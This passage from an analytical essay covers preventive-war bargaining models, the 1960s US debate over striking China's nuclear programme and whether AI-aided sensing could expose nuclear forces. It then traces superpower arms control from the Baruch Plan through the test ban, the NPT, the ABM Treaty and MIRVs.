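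Suppose two states divide the revenue of a province, worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps all the revenue from then on, and each side pays a one-off cost of 0.1, whichever period they fight in. Both states value future revenue as much as present revenue. The rising state makes the offers, and the declining state accepts or fights. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.5 in the second.

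In the second period, the declining state would expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so the rising state offers it 0.4 and keeps the rest. In the first period, the rising state would like to buy peace but can hand over at most the whole revenue, 1, so the declining state gets at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from peace. Attacking at once would give the declining state a 0.8 chance of holding the province for both periods, which is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, so it attacks.

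In general, let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c the cost of war to each side. Attacking now gives the declining state 2(1 − p₁) − c. The best possible peace gives it 1 + (1 − p₂ − c). Attacking is better whenever

p₂ > 2p₁,

that is, whenever the rival's chance of winning would more than double.

| Rival's chance of winning now | Rival's chance later | Value of attacking now | Value of the best peace | Outcome |
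| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | War |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | Peace |

The cost of war cancels out because the declining state pays it either way: by fighting now, or through a later offer that the rising state has cut by the same amount. (This holds as long as the declining state would still gain something from a later war. If the cost is higher than that, it does matter.)

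The war in the first row leaves the declining state with 1.5 and the rising state with 0.3. Both would do better if the declining state instead took all the revenue in the first period and 0.55 in the second, for totals of 1.55 and 0.45. But when the second period comes, the rising state can get away with paying 0.4, and no court or police force can make it pay 0.55.

The doubling rule depends on the game having only two periods. In Fearon's own version the rivalry never ends, and each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before. The declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². With δ at 0.9, the rise from 0.4 to 0.5 leads to war unless fighting would cost the declining state at least five periods' worth of revenue. One period's revenue is half of everything at stake in the short game but only a tenth in the long one, so conceding it does much less to prevent war.

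In this model the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a future attack. Fearon sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans without ever invading Germany, and Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war", but Fearon is more cautious. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

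### When the build-up is secret

Fearon's rising state grows stronger whatever it does, but a state that builds a weapon chooses to become stronger, and its rival can threaten to attack if it tries. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that if the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace holds because the threat of a preventive war deters the build-up. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack even without conclusive evidence.

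The province example can show why a state might be tempted to build a weapon in secret. Suppose the weaker state's chance of winning stays at 0.2 unless it builds a new weapon, which would raise it to 0.5 in the second period. If it does not build, it gets a total of 0.5 over the two periods. If it builds openly, its rival attacks and it ends up with 0.3, less than if it had not built. If it builds in secret and nobody suspects, it gets 0.8, minus the price of the weapon.

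The British panic of 1909 was a mild case of the same problem, since ministers feared there were battleships they had not counted. But a battleship took two or three years to build in a yard that was easy to find, whereas a software update can let a drone choose its own targets without changing how the drone looks. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this makes military AI a worse case than the dreadnought.

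The danger also depends on how large and sudden a shift the weapon would bring. According to Pruet and colleagues, a state that is permanently behind in AI loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but has a much stronger incentive to cripple the leader's programme first if AI would abruptly give the leader a decisive advantage. Nothing in the fighting in Ukraine or Iran so far suggests that better targeting software would double a great power's chance of winning a war, though a belief that it soon will could still be dangerous.

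*Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states can foresee how power will shift. Its states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and they fight less often than older models predict. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. Without a deal, the state waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Waiting makes sense because the programme may stall on its own, but an intelligence error can then lead to a surprise bomb or a mistaken war. They find that better monitoring may even encourage proliferation, so more transparency may not always help.

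### The American debate about striking China, 1960 to 1964

The United States faced this choice in the early 1960s. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes many of the declassified records that show how officials reasoned. In December 1960 the CIA predicted that China could test a nuclear device in 1963. Air Force intelligence thought a test might come as early as late 1961.

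President John F. Kennedy took the prospect very seriously. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman suggested to him that the United States and the Soviet Union together might "compel China to stop nuclear development". In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a study of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants. The chiefs concluded that joint action with the Soviet Union was the best option, but that even open force was not guaranteed to work.

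The Soviets were not interested. When McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised China with the Soviet ambassador in May, the ambassador objected to American plans for sharing nuclear weapons with allies and would not discuss China. In July Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a test ban, with instructions to ask whether the Soviets would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. In September Bundy and Chiang Ching-kuo, the head of Taiwan's intelligence services, discussed ways of delaying the programme. Bundy did not want to sponsor the invasion of the mainland that Taiwan's government sought.

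Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against a strike. In an October 1963 study, he argued that a Chinese bomb would change much less than his colleagues feared. It would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive. But the United States would remain vastly stronger, and even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove what the study called "this basic asymmetry". The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits the study with an immediate effect on policy, though the title seems to overstate that effect.

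In April 1964 Johnson accepted that a strike destroying the Chinese programme would weaken India's reasons for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But American planners could not be sure of hitting everything, and China could rebuild what they hit. By September President Lyndon Johnson's advisers had decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They still liked the idea of joint action with Moscow, and Bundy met the Soviet ambassador again late that month, but the meeting led to no joint action.

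China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium but found that it used uranium. Days after the test, the director of the CIA still did not know whether the uranium came from a Chinese plant or from the Soviet Union. A strike planned around plutonium production might have missed the uranium used in the bomb.

The outcome fits the bargaining model reasonably well. Robert Johnson's central argument was, in effect, that p₂ would not be much larger than p₁, and a small shift does not justify a war. But the United States may also have held back because a strike might have failed or driven China and the Soviet Union back together, or because 1964 was an election year. The case fits less well with Bas and Coe's prediction of an attack when the weapon seems imminent. The United States did not attack, even though the State Department was publicly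 preparing the world for a Chinese test in late September 1964.

### Whether AI could expose nuclear forces

The China debate was about a future weapon, but a state may also fear that its rival could disarm it with a sudden attack today. Fearon's arithmetic covers this too. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each would win a war with probability 0.7 if it struck first. If war does each side damage worth 0.1, striking first is worth 0.6 to either state. Each would need at least 0.6 of the prize to refrain from attacking, so no division can satisfy both. If the damage is worth 0.3, each needs only 0.4, and peace is possible again. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and first strikes. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out every peaceful division, since the powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks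 it mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

A country's nuclear weapons make attacking it very dangerous as long as it has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To destroy this capability, an attacker would have to find all of its rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, as the policy researcher Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez. AI matters here because it is good at finding things in large amounts of data.

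Missile submarines survive by being quiet in a large ocean. Radio waves and light travel poorly through seawater, so hunters mostly listen with passive sonar. AI could help pick out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. It could also combine sonar with other clues, such as the slight magnetic disturbance caused by a steel hull. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that seabed sensors at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give warning when a submarine leaves for patrol.

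China is working on a system of this kind called "Transparent Ocean". Its plans include listening arrays on the seabed, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and an AI layer known as the "Deep Blue Brain" to combine the data. Horowitz told the congressional commission that much of this was still in research and prototyping. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent because communicating underwater is so difficult. But he sees a growing threat to American submarines close to China, where the seas are narrower and China can lay cables from its own coast.

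The most thorough recent study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. His evidence on the algorithms comes from unclassified research, as his MIT seminar abstract notes, but navies keep their best sonar work secret.

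Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI sped up science. They imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, giving the field a century of progress by 2040. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would then be out of date before its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, and they offer no evidence for the factor of ten. AI also can't remove the time needed for sea trials and seabed cables. But the thought experiment does show that Sanchez's forecast about "the coming decades" depends on research moving at something like its usual speed.

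*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming oceans also affect how well submarines can hide, because warmer water changes how sound travels.

American missile submarines are much safer than Chinese ones. They can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and Stefanick (2025) concludes that hunting them would take enormous spending for a highly uncertain result. China keeps one of its six missile submarines at sea at a time, and CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes them as two orders of magnitude noisier than their American and Russian counterparts. CSIS judges that they would probably not survive a determined hunt even now. Better sonar processing would therefore worry China well before the United States.

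**Mobile missiles.** China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks that can scatter in a crisis. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, these missiles are extremely hard to track for long enough to strike, but easy to destroy once an attacker knows exactly where they are. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness. *AI and ISR* reports that a medium-sized constellation of them could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously, and AI could search the images far faster than human analysts.

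Horowitz replies that locating a truck is not enough to destroy it. The attacker has to track every launcher at once, pass the positions to its forces, and hit each launcher before it drives off. In the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles for six weeks without one confirmed launcher kill. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but defenders also know that attackers are looking for their launchers.

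A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and an attacker can find and destroy each one with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8 per cent, and on average two or three survive. At 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 60 per cent. Years of steady improvement in tracking could therefore have little effect on deterrence until a small final improvement has a large one. In practice, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent, since one good decoy or one failed satellite would affect many at once. That makes an attacker's chance of success harder to calculate and a strike probably less attractive.

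Defenders can also use AI to hide their forces. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute predicts better decoys, false images fed into an enemy's satellite data, and underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. Both sides in Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that copy the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. The essay concludes that any lead either side gains may be brief and hard to measure. That uncertainty could calm a crisis, because an attacker who cannot trust its picture of the enemy's forces has good reason not to strike. But it could also feed an arms race if defenders build more weapons because they can't tell whether their existing ones are still hidden.

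On present evidence, a disarming strike against the United States or Russia looks infeasible. China has more reason to worry, and North Korea more still. But governments act on what they believe about their rivals, and Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, warned that the perception alone that a rival could carry out such a strike could upset deterrence. A government that thinks its weapons might not survive an attack can order them launched on the first warning, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Horowitz expects the states with the least confidence in their second strike to be the most tempted to hand launch decisions to machines. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a strike would follow "automatically and immediately".

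## How nuclear weapons brought rivals to negotiate, 1945 to 1972

In September 1944, ten months before the first nuclear test, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. They recommended sharing the basic science and accepting international inspection, because too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States and close to their estimate.

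A country that expects to lose its lead can attack, race or bargain, and prominent Americans argued for each after 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the attempt to bargain, which had failed by the end of 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their own nuclear programmes until 1963, or their missiles until 1972.

### The American plan of 1946

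In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the US State Department asked five consultants what America should propose there. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) appeared in March. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

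The consultants first looked for a good inspection system but decided that inspection could not be the main safeguard. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its owner's intentions. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. Any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

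Governments and companies could still run facilities the plan considered harmless, including power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which was uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element. The consultants hoped the mixing would make the fuel very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists attacked the idea almost at once, and it has not held up. The whole plan depended on separating safe uses from dangerous ones, and that distinction was therefore less clear than it had seemed.

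Under the plan, the United States would hand over its knowledge and its plants in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed to discuss the plan might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The United States would reveal how to build the bomb only at the last stage, and Barnard and colleagues set no date for the country to stop making bombs.

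President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" and changed it. His main change, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, was to add penalties that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for a long debate. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. In practice this meant that the Soviet Union would open its territory to foreigners before the United States had given up any bombs.

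### The order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. His treaty would have banned the bomb and required all owners to destroy their stocks within three months, at a time when only the United States had any.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey uranium and thorium | Sign a ban on making, keeping and using atomic bombs |
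| American bombs | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority runs them | National governments keep them |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | National law, with the Security Council veto kept |
| If the deal collapses halfway | Soviet secrets are out and America still has bombs | America has no bombs and little knowledge of Soviet work |

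The order of steps, in the last row, explains most of the deadlock. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only "two cards": American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. But the Soviet order of steps was no fairer, since it would have disarmed the United States while the Soviet Union kept an atomic industry that nobody could inspect.

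Compromise was difficult because the two countries had different things to give up. The United States could destroy its bombs a few at a time and build more if the deal failed. The Soviet Union would have to reveal the locations of its mines and laboratories, which it could not make secret again once American planners had seen them.

Gromyko kept pressing for a ban on nuclear weapons without waiting for controls. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records his argument in February 1947 that if civilised nations could agree to outlaw poison gas and germ warfare, nothing should stop them from outlawing the bomb. The comparison was weaker than it sounded, because the Geneva Gas Protocol left countries able to answer a violation in kind, while Gromyko's ban would have removed the means to do so.

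At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had effectively failed, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, but talks continued until November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress).

### Competing explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a well-run American effort would have succeeded, because the other obstacles were so large. Still, American diplomacy was often poor. Truman regretted appointing Baruch, who filled his team with friends who knew little about atomic matters. Baruch then spent months on the veto, which critics at the time called a side issue. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the Security Council decided, and without the threat of war a vote to punish would mean little.

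Stalin was one obstacle to agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses telegrams from his personal files to show how closely he managed the negotiations. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed. Molotov's stated reason for this apparent concession was that the Americans were scoring points because the Soviet proposals did not mention control. The inspectors would also have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

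The Americans were not much keener. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe after most of the US Army had gone home. They also thought they had plenty of time before the Soviet Union built its own. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to process it. He compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Secrecy made this overconfidence worse. A military plan of January 1946 assumed an arsenal of 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Officials who overrated the size of their lead and how long it would last had little reason to offer generous terms.

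Even two willing governments would have faced the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy. American planners wanted to know where the Soviet atomic plants were so that no bomb could surprise them, but American bombers could have used the same information to find their targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington enough information without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow.

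They conclude that several causes were each enough to defeat the plan. They are probably right, which makes the case a poor test of any single cause. Historians know far more about American thinking than Soviet thinking, and Stalin's rejection of a lopsided offer does not prove that he would have rejected a balanced one. Gromyko's recollection is the best evidence that Stalin would have rejected a balanced offer too.

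### Why the United States did not attack

The United States seems to have had strong reasons for preventive war while it alone had nuclear weapons. A Soviet bomb would shift the strategic balance far more than the Chinese bomb that later worried Kennedy. Several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, argued for threatening war.

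The United States mostly lacked the means to attack the Soviet nuclear programme. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners struggled to find targets because they knew little about where the programme was. The Soviet army could have answered an attack by occupying much of Western Europe. The American public was also tired of war, and officials who expected the monopoly to last for years saw no hurry. Their overconfidence may therefore have helped to prevent an attack, although it also weakened the case for a deal.

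After the Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly, the United States entered an arms race. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of a scientific committee chaired by Oppenheimer. In 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the government to postpone the first full-scale test and offer the Soviet Union an agreement that neither country would conduct one. Each country could have checked the other's compliance for itself, because the explosion would be very hard to hide. The government went ahead with the test that November, using a device roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. The two countries' combined arsenals rose from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

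### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American aircraft over Cuba, and another American aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace. American sailors also dropped practice depth charges that day to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

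The two leaders had negotiated all this over slow channels. One long letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy in full, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled handing urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install the "hotline", a direct teletype line between Washington and Moscow, which opened that August. This confidence-building measure needed no inspectors, and neither side lost anything if the other stopped using it.

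The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed on 5 August 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. Public pressure for a ban had grown since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died. Talks began in 1958 but kept failing over underground tests, which could look like small earthquakes on instruments in another country. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and Khrushchev was offering three. The negotiators finally reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

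The Soviet Union's change of position is unusually good evidence that the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Soviet Union rejected an American and British offer to ban all but underground nuclear tests. A year later it accepted much the same terms. The military balance had hardly changed in between and was very unequal. In 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had a little over 3,000. But other things had changed. Both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty, and this gave him a reason to show that dealing with the West could bring benefits.

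The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did much for public health but little for arms control. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an active underground programme in return for their support. France and China, which had the most to learn from atmospheric tests, refused to sign.

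### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 Kennedy said publicly that he feared a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China's first test in October 1964 made that look more likely. Neither superpower wanted this, which gave them something to agree on while they kept building weapons against each other.

The main obstacle to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was Washington's proposal for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several allied countries. The plan was meant partly to satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb. Moscow saw it as the first step towards a German bomb, and the Soviet ambassador had complained about it to McGeorge Bundy in 1963. Once the Johnson administration let the plan die, progress was fairly quick. The superpowers put forward identical drafts in August 1967, leaving the article on inspection blank, and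 the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. All other members promise not to acquire any, and they accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body founded in 1957. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

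The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on inspectors visiting nuclear plants run by national governments, a method that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had judged too weak in 1946. It could use this method because the inspections applied only to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the text, did not have to reveal their secrets to each other and gave up almost nothing they wanted. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join, and all three built nuclear weapons.

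### Why both sides gave up missile defence

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued against ABMs at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defending one's people was moral and attacking others was not. McNamara's argument was about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If a country could destroy most of its rival's missiles in a surprise attack, even a mediocre defence might stop the few that survived. The rival would have to build many more missiles to be sure of retaliating.

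President Lyndon Johnson also had more practical reasons. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a history of the treaty that followed, he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes and did not want an expensive race in missile defence. He feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone, so he wanted the Soviet Union to hold back too. The two sides agreed in 1968 to begin the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them until November 1969, when Richard Nixon was president.

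Nixon wanted missile defences, as did his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, who believed that American electronics would produce a much better system than anything the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. Congress nearly rejected it that August, when the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase and the vice president had to break the tie.

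The vote changed Laird's and Packard's position. They reasoned that if Congress would pay for only two sites, a treaty should hold the Soviet Union to about the same number. Their rivals in the State Department also wanted a low limit, but because they thought all missile defences were dangerous. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites on each side, and the Soviet negotiators immediately accepted the idea of a low limit.

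Laird and Packard soon regretted it. When Congress seemed more willing to pay, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and the two delegations spent much of a year discussing versions of this idea. Nixon eventually concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers. The ABM Treaty, which he and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972, allowed each side two sites. They later cut this to one.

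American supporters of the ABM Treaty disagreed about its purpose. Officials who thought missile defences were inherently dangerous got an indefinite ban on nationwide systems. Those who hoped for an American advantage won the right to continue research, operate a small system, and leave the treaty if "supreme interests" required it. They expected the United States to withdraw one day, and it eventually did. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once. The ABM case supports this well for the American side, but it shows much less about why the Soviet Union agreed, because Soviet records are thin.

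A second agreement, signed the same day, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Together the two are known as SALT I. The freeze allowed the United States 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side could also have several hundred missiles on submarines, and the Soviet limit was again higher. Nixon could accept lower limits because the agreement did not count bombers, of which the United States had many more, or the warheads on each missile.

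### What had changed since 1946

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated even though they remained hostile to each other. Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbour less than three weeks before the Moscow summit, and Brezhnev still received him, although the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam.

Rough parity best explains SALT I. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how American policy depended on the size of the American lead. While the lead was large, Washington tried to preserve it. As it shrank, each side came to rely on its ability to retaliate, and arms control then dealt with the weapons that threatened that ability. They date the end of most of the advantage to the early 1960s, which is too early if measured by warhead numbers, though the Soviet Union could by then have destroyed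 several American cities. It drew level in land-based missiles only around 1969, when the talks opened. In 1964, when the United States was still far ahead, the Soviet Union had refused Johnson's proposal for a freeze on missiles.

The 1946 plans failed because one side had to go first, and parity removed that problem. Two sides with roughly equal arsenals can give up the same amount at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength, in nuclear and conventional forces, among the very different circumstances that might have saved international control in 1946.

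But parity cannot explain the agreements of 1963, when the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis explains them better, and its effects seem to have been quick but limited. Within ten months of the crisis, the two sides agreed on a hotline and a treaty whose terms had already been proposed. Neither agreement required a country to give up a weapon it had. Limits on missiles and missile defences took nearly another decade.

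Better intelligence helped make both the 1963 test ban and the 1972 SALT agreements possible. In 1946 the United States could learn about Soviet nuclear plants only by sending people to see them. By the 1960s instruments outside a country could detect an atmospheric test, and satellites could count missile silos. Negotiators therefore banned only the tests they could detect from abroad, and they limited launchers because they could not count warheads. Without better intelligence, parity would probably not have been enough for an agreement, because each side would have had to trust the other's figures.

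The evidence that cost mattered is clearer on the American side. McNamara warned in 1967 that a full defence against Soviet missiles might cost $40 billion, more than half of that year's defence budget, and that the Soviet Union could overcome it by adding warheads. This argument applied much less to offensive missiles, which were fairly cheap to build once designed. That may be one reason the ABM limits were strict and the limits on offensive missiles were loose.

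The influence of contacts between experts is the hardest to judge. American and Soviet scientists had met at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, explained why missile defences could make war more likely, but they did not convince the Soviet participants. Kosygin still rejected the argument in 1967, but by 1970 his government was ready to limit the defences almost to nothing. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists much of the credit for this change. It is equally possible that the Soviet government changed its position because it noticed that its Moscow system did not work very well and that an American one might work better.

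### The missed chance to ban multiple warheads

In 1970 the United States' one remaining large technical lead was in MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), and the negotiators again failed to reach an agreement on them. MIRVs are warheads that a single missile carries and releases towards separate targets. American engineers developed them largely to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, since a few dozen interceptors cannot stop hundreds of warheads.

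| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First MIRV flight test | August 1968 | 1973 |
| First deployment | June 1970 | About 1975 |

The best time to ban MIRVs was before the first American test. Each side could watch the other's missile tests from a distance, and no military would rely on a MIRV it had never flown. After a successful series of tests, a ban became much harder to check, because a missile with three warheads looks the same in its silo as a missile with one. Some American officials and senators recognized this. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons, including MIRVs.

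That same month the two governments exchanged offers in the SALT talks. The United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with inspections, but not their production. It had already done most of its testing, and the Soviet Union had not started. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up, and it refused inspections. As in 1946, each side's offer would have left that side in the better position if the deal collapsed. Neither government tried very hard to bridge the gap. The Pentagon wanted the weapon, the White House valued the lead, and the Soviet military probably preferred matching the Americans to stopping them. SALT I therefore did not limit MIRVs.

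The ABM Treaty removed the main reason for MIRVs just as the United States was installing them. But limits on launchers made extra warheads more attractive, since they were now the easiest way to add firepower. During the 1970s, American long-range warheads roughly doubled in number and Soviet ones roughly tripled, while the number of missiles changed little.

MIRVs also made a first strike look more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and two warheads aimed at a silo have a 90 per cent chance of destroying it.

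| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Defender's missiles left | Attacker's missiles left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 550 | 0 |
| 3 | 667 | 100 | 333 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 800 |

With one warhead per missile, the attacker can cover only 500 silos. It destroys 450 of them but uses up its whole force, which leaves it worse off than its victim. With ten warheads per missile, it destroys 900 silos and keeps four-fifths of its missiles. Even this strike would not disarm the victim, whose submarines at sea could still retaliate. But the advantage of striking first gives a government in a crisis a reason to fire its land-based missiles before it loses them.

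The American lead in missiles with multiple, separately targeted warheads (MIRVs) lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so they could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered the technique. The heaviest carried up to ten, while the American Minuteman III carried three. By the late 1970s, American strategists feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

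## Rules made before a weapon was widely used

Kissinger's regret about MIRVs illustrates a general problem in controlling technology: by the time the danger was clear, neither superpower was willing to stop.

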